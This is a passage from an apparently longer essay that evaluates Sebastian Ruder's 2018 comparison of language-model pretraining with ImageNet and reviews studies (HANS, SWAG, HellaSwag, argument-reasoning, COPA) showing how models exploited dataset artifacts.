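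A trained person gets about 5% of ImageNet images wrong. AlexNet was a deep neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Ruder says it performed 41% better than the next-best entry. Sutskever later co-wrote OpenAI's 2017 paper on sentiment.

The second development mattered more for Ruder's comparison. In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues trained their own copy of AlexNet on the contest images and froze its weights. They then ran other photographs through it and trained a simple classifier on the output of a late layer.

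| Task | Best earlier accuracy | With the frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in 101 categories | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Species of birds | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Scenes, such as an abbey or a diner | 38.0% | 40.9% |

The bird result also uses an existing method for locating the parts of a bird. The scene result is a small gain, but the network had only learned to name objects. Donahue and colleagues published the network's parameters, so other researchers could skip the compute-intensive training. Their design is close to ELMo's, but fine-tuning the pretrained network itself later became the usual practice in vision.

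Ruder cites *DeCAF* for the claim that fine-tuning gave "good performance" with one example per category. This overstates the result. Donahue and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and with one example per category their accuracy on the 101 categories was 33.0%, which is far better than random guessing but too low for practical use.

### Ruder's argument

Ruder begins by claiming that vision gained from pretraining whole networks, while language researchers had pretrained only the bottom layer. In an ImageNet network, the lower layers learn to detect edges, and the higher ones learn to detect patterns and whole objects. Starting from word vectors, he writes, is like starting a vision model with only the layers that detect edges. ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT-1 pretrain the higher layers too. As evidence of how much vision had gained, he cites *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, in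 which Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) wrote that people would now consider it "foolhardy" to skip supervised pretraining.

Four months after the essay, two members of the same Facebook team published a result that weakens this premise. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained a network to find objects in the 118,000 photographs of the COCO dataset, starting once from parameters pretrained on ImageNet and once from random ones. On a common training schedule, the pretrained network scored 40.3 out of 100 in average precision and the randomly initialized one scored 36.8. With three times as much training, the randomly initialized network scored 41.3 and the pretrained one 41.1. The two also scored about the same when trained on only a tenth of the photographs. He and colleagues suggested that ImageNet pretraining was "a historical workaround" for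 a shortage of data or computing power.

COCO has around seven labeled objects per photograph, so the COCO result tells us little about a task like RTE, which has 2,500 examples, and Ruder's case was strongest for small datasets. Still, language researchers were adopting the pretraining approach from vision just as some leading vision researchers were starting to doubt it.

Ruder says a good pretraining dataset should have millions of examples and be representative of the problems in the field. He admits that these two requirements are what is left "without any more concrete insights", and the support for them is thin. Earlier studies he cites had found that cutting the number of images per category, or the number of categories, did little harm, which fits poorly with the size requirement.

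There was also some doubt about how representative ImageNet was. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other image datasets. A network's ImageNet accuracy strongly predicted its accuracy on the other datasets after fine-tuning (correlation 0.96). However, pretraining on ImageNet barely helped on two small datasets of closely related categories.

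Ruder argues that language modelling meets both requirements. Among the alternatives he considers, the SQuAD question-answering set has just over 100,000 questions, the Stanford inference corpus has 570,000 pairs, and the largest translation sets have about 40 million sentence pairs. Existing language-modelling benchmarks had up to a billion words, and anyone could add more because the text needs no labels. He also worried that human annotators leave cues in their datasets that a model can exploit. Unlabelled text is also attractive for the more than 4,500 languages with over 1,000 speakers, many of which developers of language software had neglected.

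Ruder uses the unfinished sentence "The service was poor, but the food was" to argue that next-word prediction is representative. A model that predicts "delicious" has to choose a word that suits food and recognize that "but" reverses the sentiment of "poor", which takes grammar, meaning and a little knowledge of restaurants. The example shows what perfect prediction would require, but a network with a perplexity of 40 may not have learned any of it, because learning common word patterns also improves predictions. Ruder therefore also cites experiments in which language models had learned long-distance dependencies, hierarchical structure and sentiment.

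His last premise is that the three systems had settled the matter in practice. He calls the results "overwhelming empirical proof" and says that ELMo's improvements were often 10–20% over the state of the art. Compared with the best earlier systems, however, ELMo closed 16% of the gap to a perfect score on semantic roles, 10% on coreference and 9% on SQuAD, but under 4% on the other three tasks. The gains are larger, from 6% to 25%, when compared with the same models without ELMo. All six scores rose, so the results support his premise, though less strongly than "overwhelming" suggests.

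From all this Ruder concluded that "in a year's time" practitioners would very likely download pretrained language models instead of pretrained word vectors.

### Bias learning

Ruder also looked for a reason why pretraining transfers, and found a possible one in Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). Any learning program chooses a function from a limited set, called its hypothesis space. If the space is small and contains a good function, a few examples are enough to find it. An expert usually designs the space, but Baxter worked out when a program can select a good space itself from its experience with other tasks.

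He treats a task as a probability distribution $P$ over inputs and their right answers, and an environment as a distribution $Q$ over tasks. Recognising faces is an environment, for example, with one task for each face. A hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ is good if, on average over the environment, the best function in it makes few errors:

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})=\int \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{er}_P(h)\,dQ(P)$$

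The program cannot calculate this, because it doesn't know $Q$. It sees only $n$ tasks drawn from the environment, with $m$ examples of each, and it can measure the average error on those, $\hat{\mathrm{er}}_{\mathbf{z}}(\mathcal{H})$. Baxter proves that if $n$ and $m$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis space under consideration satisfies

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})\le\hat{\mathrm{er}}_{\mathbf{z}}(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon$$

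A space that works on the training tasks will therefore also work, on average, on new tasks from the same environment. For neural networks that share features across tasks, the number of examples needed per task scales as $a+b/n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures how many kinds of features are possible. Suppose, ignoring constants, that $a$ is 100 and $b$ is 10,000. A task learned alone would need 10,100 examples, while each of 100 related tasks learned together would need 200.

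Ruder describes an ImageNet network as learning a thousand yes-or-no tasks, one per category, and a language model as learning one for every word in its vocabulary. Baxter counts tasks the same way when he splits the recognition of a group of people into one task per face. But Baxter's theorem applies only when new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks. Predicting whether the next word is "delicious" belongs with the other next-word tasks, but judging whether one sentence entails another may fall outside their environment, where the theorem gives no guarantee. In one experiment Baxter mentions, which meets the condition, a measure of similarity trained on 400 Japanese characters was used to learn 2,600 new ones. Even within the environment, the guarantee covers only average performance, and performance on a particular task can still be terrible.

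The theory explains how practice on many tasks could make the next one easier to learn, but only experiments like GPT-1's could show whether next-word prediction counts as practice for entailment. Ruder didn't claim that the theory settled this, and wrote that the field needed much more research on why language modelling transfers so well.

### The limits Ruder stated

Ruder listed several weaknesses of language modelling. He called it "only a proxy to true language understanding". He thought a single monolithic model was badly equipped for some tasks, such as following characters through a story, where a model must work out which phrases refer to the same person. He also wrote that language models capture only what is in their training data, and that most common-sense knowledge is hard to learn from text and has to come from elsewhere.

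ELMo's record on coreference had already weakened the example about characters a little. But ELMo set that record by feeding vectors to an existing model designed for coreference, which is compatible with Ruder's view that the language model alone would not be enough. He held his position on common sense through the end of the year. In his December review, *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP* (2018), he named it as one of the most important directions for the field. In the same paragraph, he noted that SWAG, a new dataset meant to teach models some common sense, "was solved unexpectedly quickly", but he did not say whether this had changed his mind.

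Ruder's essay compares the effect of pretrained language models on NLP with the effect of ImageNet models on computer vision. It does not predict that breakthroughs in language would revolutionise AI as a whole, although *Natural Language Processing Models Get Literate*, a look back at 2019 from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, credits Ruder with that prediction.

### How well the comparison holds

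The comparison is very good as a description of how people would use the models. In both fields, a well-funded group trains a network once and publishes the parameters, and others adapt them to a task with far fewer labels. People in both fields also had to choose between freezing the parameters and fine-tuning them.

Language-model pretraining differed from ImageNet in its training data. People had to label every ImageNet image, which limited the size of the dataset, and by 2017 the winning network made fewer than half as many errors as a person. The organisers then retired the classification contest. Next-word prediction had no similar limits in sight. ELMo and GPT-1 were trained on a tiny part of what people had written, and a perplexity near 40 left a lot to learn.

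But vision researchers were also moving away from hand labels, and in 2018 they were further along. Mahajan and colleagues pretrained networks on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, using users' hashtags as labels. One of these networks trained for about 22 days on 336 graphics processors, or 7,400 GPU-days, while GPT-1 took 240 GPU-days. The ratio of 30 is rough because the processors may have differed, but in mid-2018 pretraining on a giant scale was happening in vision, at Facebook.

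*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) had already found that detection scores grow with the logarithm of the number of pretraining images, up to 300 million, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Mahajan and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern in classification, though the gains slowed slightly beyond a billion images. Their best network reached 85.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. In object detection on COCO, however, 3,000 times more pretraining data raised the score only from 43.7 to 45.2. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that the benefit "diminishes rapidly". Vision researchers still kept increasing the scale, and *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports better models from nearly 3 billion roughly labelled images.

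In vision, more pretraining helped most on tasks that resembled the pretraining task, and not very much elsewhere. Anyone who took the comparison with vision seriously in 2018 therefore had a reason to expect modest gains from scale. If pretraining works the same way for text as for images, this pattern is evidence for the transfer reading and against the general-capability reading.

The comparison clearly fails in one respect. An ImageNet network takes in a photograph and outputs probabilities for 1,000 fixed categories. The hashtag networks had up to 17,000 categories, but the list was still fixed, and the best list depended on the later task. There is no way to ask such a network how many dogs are in the picture. A next-word predictor takes in text and produces text, and the text can describe a task. Ruder's own example comes close to this. Completing "The service was poor, but the food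 was" is a test of next-word prediction and also a small question about sentiment. OpenAI's zero-shot test of GPT-1 on film reviews worked in the same way.

Ruder briefly mentions that pretrained models "are even able to perform zero-shot learning". His comparison with ImageNet gave him no reason to discuss this further, because pretrained vision networks, as people used them, always needed a new output layer and some labelled examples before they could perform a new task.

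### The decathlon proposal

Other researchers were also working on giving a model its task in words. A month before Ruder's essay, McCann, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce (2018) proposed in *The Natural Language Decathlon* that a single model should do ten tasks, with no task-specific parts. They wrote that general models "cannot emerge" while the field concentrates on one dataset and one metric at a time. McCann had led the earlier work on reusing a translation network.

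"The Natural Language Decathlon" turned every task into a question about a passage. For translation, the passage is an English sentence and the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" For inference, the question contains the hypothesis and the words "entailment, neutral, or contradiction". The model writes its answer one word at a time, taking each word from the passage, the question or a general vocabulary.

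For the total score, McCann and colleagues added up the ten task scores, each out of 100. Their best joint model scored 571.7. Adding up the scores of ten copies of the model, each trained on one task, gives 586.1, so the price of generality was small overall. It was very uneven:

| Task | Ten separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| English-to-German translation | 25.5 | 13.7 |
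| Inference (MNLI) | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST) | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| Extracting relations of unseen kinds | 15.6 | 34.7 |

The joint model did more than twice as well on the relation-extraction task, which tests a model on kinds of relations absent from its training data. It also had some success on datasets it had never trained on, scoring 62% on the Stanford inference pairs, where guessing gives about 33%, and 82.1% on the sentiment of Amazon reviews. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry", accuracy fell only a little.

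These zero-shot results are more varied than GPT-1's, but the model had much more help from labelled data. It was trained on MNLI's labelled pairs before it was tested on the Stanford pairs, and on labelled film reviews before the Amazon ones. GPT-1 scored about 80% on film reviews without any sentiment labels. The ten tasks supplied nearly 1.9 million labelled examples in total, and most new abilities would have required another dataset. The joint model also did much worse on individual tasks. It scored 69.2 on MNLI, compared with 82.1 for a fine-tuned GPT-1, although the two scores come from different test examples.

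McCann and colleagues aimed directly at generality and expected it to come from training on many labelled tasks. Ruder favoured training on raw text, which is cheaper and far more plentiful than labelled data, but expected each task to need its own adapted model. Neither Ruder's essay nor the decathlon paper proposed combining the two approaches by training a network only on raw text and then asking it questions in words.

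### Scoring the one-year forecast

Ruder's forecast had a deadline of July 2019, and its outcome was uncertain when he made it. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a survey updated after BERT came out, noted that pretrained models were popular in vision and said that a similar trend in NLP "remains to be seen".

Researchers took up the models quickly. By December 2018 Ruder was calling them probably the year's most significant trend in NLP. The company Hugging Face built a free software library for downloading and fine-tuning them. Its paper, *HuggingFace's Transformers* (2019), first appeared that October and refers to "the pervasive adoption of pretraining methods". Hugging Face had an interest in saying so because it distributes pretrained models, and it later revised the paper. Still, the library's purpose was almost exactly what Ruder had described.

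The forecast was too early in predicting that word vectors would go away. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, counted citations in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers. In 2019, 21% of its papers cited GloVe. By their count, only BERT and the original Transformer paper were ever cited by a larger share in a single year. BERT reached 46.7%, but that was in 2021. Citations are an imperfect guide, because a paper can cite GloVe without using it and many papers from 2019 describe work from 2018. But they suggest that many researchers were still downloading word vectors when the year was up.

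Ruder wrote about practitioners, but the evidence about people outside research is poor. Kaggle's *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2019* (2019) surveyed members of a website for data scientists and found that linear regression and decision trees were still the most common methods. But most data scientists don't work on language, and the published summary has no separate figures for those who do.

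On balance, Ruder was right about the direction but expected the replacement somewhat too soon. One of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed had previously worked in vision and remembered the rise of BERT as a repeat of the years after AlexNet, when every other paper seemed to fine-tune an ImageNet network on some new dataset. This strongly supports Ruder's picture of how people would use these models. It doesn't help decide between the transfer reading and the bolder ones, because practitioners would have downloaded BERT for its scores whether or not it understood anything.

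## What dataset artifacts showed about high scores

Here are three hypotheses from the Stanford inference corpus. They all belong to the same premise, a photo caption, which is missing here:

- "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

The premise entails one of these sentences, contradicts another and leaves the third open. Telling them apart should require the premise, but they are easy to guess without it. The sentence about money is probably the contradiction, because adding "not" to a true caption is a quick way to write a false one. The sentence about the family is probably the open one, because captions rarely give people's motives. That leaves the sentence about the loading dock as the entailment, and "at least three people" seems like a detail made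 vague to keep the sentence true. All three guesses are right for the actual premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock".

The word "not" and the added motive are dataset artifacts, accidental patterns that reveal the answer without requiring the skill the dataset is supposed to test. If a program can use them too, a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that the program can tell what follows from a sentence.

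### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

The bamboo example comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), in which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. This kind of test is called a partial-input baseline. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It scored 67.0% on the Stanford corpus, where always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI, which has more varied text, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

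To find the giveaway words, they measured how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word,label)=\log\frac{p(word,label)}{p(word)\,p(label)}$$

The value is zero if the word is unrelated to the label and positive if the two tend to occur together. "Animal" and "outdoors" go with entailment, because workers replaced a specific word like "dog" with a general one. "Tall", "sad" and "favorite" go with the neutral label, because they add a plausible detail. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" go with contradiction, "cat" probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length also helps predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Even the most informative words are fairly rare, so fastText must have combined many weak clues.

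In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier was an LSTM that read the hypothesis in both directions, starting from GloVe word vectors.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (Stanford) | Workers wrote them | 34.3 | 69.0 |
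| MNLI (development set) | Workers wrote them | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | Software wrote them | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
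| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The classifier beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published system, which had used the premises and scored 80.6%. On the other four datasets it learned nothing beyond the most common label. The problem was therefore widespread, and worst in the Stanford corpus, but it is not inherent to inference questions.

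A model that scores well without seeing the premise isn't always exploiting a flaw in the dataset. One SciTail hypothesis is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which anyone who knows some biology can accept without reading a premise. Poliak and colleagues allow that such knowledge may count as part of understanding language, but learning that "not" usually signals a contradiction should not count.

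To test how much leading inference models depended on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues sorted the test questions into "Easy" ones, which fastText got right without the premise, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. They scored three models on each group. ESIM, the model that ELMo's developers had built on, scored 92.6% on the Easy questions of the Stanford corpus and 71.3% on the Hard ones. On MNLI, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its success.

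That is fair, but the same numbers also show that ESIM was using the premise. The Hard questions are the ones fastText got wrong, so a model with only fastText's clues would do terribly on them, and ESIM got more than two-thirds right. It could still have been comparing the two sentences crudely, for example by counting shared words.

Both papers predate BERT. They tested simple classifiers and the inference models of the time, but not ELMo, ULMFiT or GPT-1. Their findings are about the datasets, two of which the pretrained systems soon used to set records. Other researchers tested whether BERT used the clues over the following year.

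### SWAG and HellaSwag

Some researchers tried to build datasets without these artifacts. In August 2018, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues released *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The correct ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one wrong ending is "smiles with someone as the music plays".

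In about three-quarters of the questions, the right ending is a real caption, and in the rest it is a machine-written one that a worker ranked best. Software produced the wrong endings by a method called adversarial filtering:

1. An LSTM language model writes 1,023 possible endings for each scene.
2. The program splits the questions at random into a training part and a test part. It trains a group of simple classifiers on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones by style, such as length and common words.
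3. In the test part, it swaps wrong endings that the classifiers spotted easily for ones that fool them.
4. It repeats this with new random splits until the classifiers do little better than chance.

People then checked the questions and threw out gibberish. The best model, ESIM with ELMo vectors, scored 59.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Five workers voting together scored 88%. Zellers and colleagues thought the gap left plenty of room for research but warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain".

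BERT came out two months later and scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how. They fine-tuned and tested BERT-large on versions of SWAG with parts removed:

| What BERT-large received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The scene and the four endings | 86.7% |
| The endings only | 74.8% |
| The endings only, with the words of each in random order | 60.4% |

BERT did slightly better with no scene and scrambled endings than ELMo had done on the complete question. The problem was the LSTM that wrote the wrong endings. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because it could still identify even the LSTM's most deceptive endings as machine-written. When GPT-1 wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

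The endings-only score shows how well BERT could do using only the style of the endings. It doesn't show how BERT chose its answers when it also had the scene, since a model can use the scene even on questions it could have answered from style. But a dataset on which a model can score 75% without seeing the scene can't support a claim of near-human common sense.

SWAG's replacement, HellaSwag, has 70,000 questions drawn from video captions and WikiHow how-to articles. GPT-1 generated the wrong answers, and BERT-large was used to filter them. People scored 95.6%, BERT-large 47.3%, GPT-1 41.7% and ESIM with ELMo 33.3%. A BERT-large fine-tuned on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so most of what it had learned from SWAG's 73,000 training questions was specific to that dataset.

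The 48-point gap between people and BERT on HellaSwag depends partly on how the questions were selected. The filter kept wrong endings that BERT mistook for correct ones, and human checkers then replaced those that people found realistic. This selected questions that were hard for BERT and easy for people. With the weaker BERT-base as the filter, BERT-large scored 63% instead of 47.3%, so the gap was smaller. HellaSwag shows that many such questions exist, which was not apparent from SWAG, but the 47.3% score does not measure how much common sense BERT had.

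### The argument-reasoning test

SWAG's flaw inflated BERT's score. In another test, a flaw could account for all of BERT's apparent success. Each question has a claim, a reason and two possible linking assumptions, called warrants, and the system has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. One question, in simpler words:

- Claim: Google's monopoly is not harmful.
- Reason: Nobody is forced to search with Google.
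- Warrant A: Rival search engines do not send their users to Google.
- Warrant B: Rival search engines all send their users to Google.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test in which each question gives a claim, a reason and two further statements. One statement makes the reason support the claim, and the other makes it support the opposite claim. The paper said that nobody could solve the test by looking only at which words and phrases occur. In a public contest, only one system scored above 60%, where guessing gives 50%. BERT-large reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for people with no training in the task.

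Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were suspicious, since nothing in the data supplies the necessary facts about search engines and monopolies. They looked for words that gave the answer away. Let $\alpha_k$ be the number of questions in which exactly one warrant contains the word $k$, $c_k$ the number of those in which it is the correct warrant, and $n$ the number of questions. The productivity and coverage of the word are:

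$$\pi_k=\frac{c_k}{\alpha_k},\qquad \xi_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

The word "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61, meaning that it can be used to choose a warrant on 64% of the questions, and choosing the warrant that contains it is right on 61% of those. Using this rule and guessing on the remaining questions gives an accuracy of about 57%. "Not" was the strongest of many such cues.

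BERT scored 71% in its best run when given only the warrants. Niven and Kao then removed the clues by adding a copy of each question with the claim negated, so that "Google is a harmful monopoly" goes with warrant B. Each warrant was now right in one copy and wrong in the other, so its wording no longer indicated the answer. BERT, trained on the original questions and tested on the balanced ones, scored 53% in its best run and 50% on average. They concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

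The conclusion is hard to avoid for this BERT model on this dataset. But the dataset had only 1,210 training questions, and BERT failed to train at all in 5 of 20 runs. The 77% score was the best of the 20, and the median was 71%. The finding strongly refutes one surprising score, but it is weaker evidence about what BERT could learn from more or better examples.

A year earlier, Niven and Kao had reported in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018) that their LSTM model lost fairly little accuracy when they left out the claims. They suggested that the model was "not necessarily learning the intended task".

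### HANS

MNLI was a more important dataset to examine, because BERT's developers used it for much of their own analysis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models compared premise and hypothesis superficially. They defined three rules of thumb that usually work on MNLI and built a test set, HANS, of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The rule being tested gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

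The table lists accuracy on the pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer. Chance accuracy is 50% because HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

| The premise entails... | A pair where this is wrong | ESIM | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 1% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 2% | 4% |
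| any complete clause or phrase in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1% | 16% |

BERT had scored 84% on MNLI, but on this test it labeled almost every pair an entailment. It scored between 95% and 99% on the pairs where the rules work. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it was wrong every time. In sentences with "if" or "unless", it was right about half the time when the hypothesis was the clause after that word, and never when it was the other clause.

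HANS is somewhat hard for people too. Online workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. But the online workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%), so their mistakes don't look like BERT's.

One cause is that training rewards only right answers on MNLI, and the lexical-overlap rule nearly always gives them when it applies. Out of nearly 393,000 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that fit the rule and 261 that break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model can handle them by learning one more shortcut.

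McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS. BERT might just have memorised the templates, so they also trained it with some types of pair left out. Accuracy on pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker" rose from 22% to 98% even though BERT had seen no such pairs in training, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that it had not trained on. The extra training also helped on another team's test, which used comparisons such as which of two animals is nastier. On examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

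McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed MNLI rather than the models' limits. Earlier work had found that BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT had the relevant grammatical information, but fine-tuning on MNLI did little to train it to use that information.

### Heinzerling's answer to the ImageNet comparison

In 2019, a year after publishing Ruder's essay on NLP's ImageNet moment, The Gradient published a reply, *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, by Benjamin Heinzerling of the Japanese research institute RIKEN and Tohoku University. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do simple intellectual tasks but was picking up involuntary cues from its handler. Heinzerling accepted that pretraining was the equivalent of ImageNet for language, but wrote that if the field was following computer vision, it also seemed "doomed to repeat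 its failures". One of his examples is an image classifier whose developers claimed it could recognise criminals' faces, when it was detecting smiles.

Ruder favoured pretraining on raw text partly because he worried about cues left by annotators. But ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT are all then trained on labelled examples, which reintroduces those cues. A better pretrained network may even find them faster. Niven and Kao noticed that BERT depended less than simpler models on the single strongest cue word, and took this as a sign that it could exploit subtler combinations of cues.

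Heinzerling's proposals were mostly about datasets. He wanted builders to delete part of each question, shuffle the words or replace the nouns and verbs at random, and check that scores fall. He also suggested treating a new dataset as a public test version, during which researchers would claim only a score on that dataset and not an ability. He wrote that nobody was calling large models like BERT useless, and that he had found them useful in his own work. But he asked for scepticism about reports of near-human understanding.

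### What the evidence supports

A partial-input baseline like fastText's 67% is enough to show that a dataset is flawed, regardless of how other models perform. Readers can easily draw a much broader conclusion from these experiments than the results support.

Showing that a particular model takes shortcuts requires a test where the shortcut does not lead to the correct answer. HANS and the balanced argument test both do this, and the BERT models tested on them did very badly. This is good evidence against the view that BERT's high scores showed understanding. It does little to weaken the view that they showed the benefits of transfer learning, because the pretrained model still came out ahead. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, compared with 77% for ESIM, and its score of 16% on two parts of HANS, though very poor, was well above ESIM's 1%.

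The claim that matters for the general-capability reading is that no amount of pretraining would get a model past such shortcuts. None of these experiments establishes that claim by itself. HANS tested one pretrained Transformer, in its smaller size, after fine-tuning on data that rewarded the shortcuts. Establishing the claim would require failures that persist as models grow, or when the training data no longer rewards shortcuts.

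Heinzerling helped test what happens when shortcuts stop working. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) uses COPA, a small dataset about cause and effect. A typical question is why a woman hummed to herself, and the choices are that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous. A model given only the answer choices still scored 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. The researchers put the questions this model always got right into an easy group and the rest into a hard one. For every training question, they then wrote another with the same choices, such as why a woman trembled, so that each choice was right once and wrong once.

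| Fine-tuned on | BERT-large, easy | BERT-large, hard | RoBERTa-large, easy | RoBERTa-large, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 83.9% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Balanced questions | 74.7% | 74.4% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

After balanced training, BERT's advantage on the easy questions disappeared, which confirms that it had been using the cues. But its accuracy was still about 74% on both groups, whereas on the argument test it had fallen to chance. The small gain on the hard questions may just come from having twice as many training examples, since BERT scored 72.8% with the original number. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text, did much better throughout, and the extra pretraining is the obvious candidate explanation.

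*HellaSwag* comes closest of these papers to arguing for a ceiling on accuracy. Zellers and colleagues plotted accuracy against pretraining time for the models they had and extended the line. They forecast that, unless algorithms improved, reaching human accuracy would take a billion hours on a single graphics processor, or over 100,000 years. The computing time is discouraging, but the forecast assumes that accuracy keeps rising with more pretraining.

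### Larger and better-pretrained models

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested whether more pretraining reduces the use of shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned the models on QQP, the Quora question pairs in GLUE, and tested them on PAWS, whose pairs use nearly the same words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

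| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The network without pretraining scored 50% on HANS, the same as a model that always answers "entailment". Among the pretrained models, accuracy rose with model size and the amount of pretraining text. If RoBERTa-large still got almost all the true entailments right, its 77.1% accuracy means it also got a little over half of the misleading pairs right, up from about an eighth for the BERT model in McCoy and colleagues' paper about a year earlier.

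Part of the improvement came from longer fine-tuning. BERT's MNLI score levels off after the usual three or four passes over the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. With long fine-tuning, BERT-base reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in the earlier work, so some of BERT's failure on HANS was due to researchers stopping when the MNLI score levelled off.

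Less encouragingly, Tu and colleagues also found that the gains came from rare counterexamples in MNLI, which pretrained models could learn from and models without pretraining couldn't. They counted 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise doesn't entail it. (McCoy and colleagues, counting differently, had found 261.) When Tu and colleagues deleted the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap, which made up 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models fell back to near chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random examples didn't cause a similar drop.

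Larger models and more pretraining text did not help on PAWS, where every model scored below 50%. Tu and colleagues think QQP has too few counterexamples for such long, complex sentences. When they trained the models directly on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%, so the models could learn the distinction but needed many examples. Pretraining helped them learn from a few exceptions, but it did not let them work out a pattern that was absent from the training data. In 2020, people could therefore cite PAWS as evidence of a ceiling or HANS as evidence against one.

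*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that copies of BERT with similar scores on the ordinary test set can differ widely on HANS, so a single HANS score can't be treated as a fact about BERT in general. The standard score also doesn't distinguish a copy that relies on word overlap from one that relies on it less.

### Bowman on underclaiming

Samuel Bowman led the work on the Stanford corpus and co-authored the paper that exposed its artifacts. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he argued that the criticism had gone too far and that researchers were describing language models as less capable than they were, often by citing failures of old models as if they applied to new ones.

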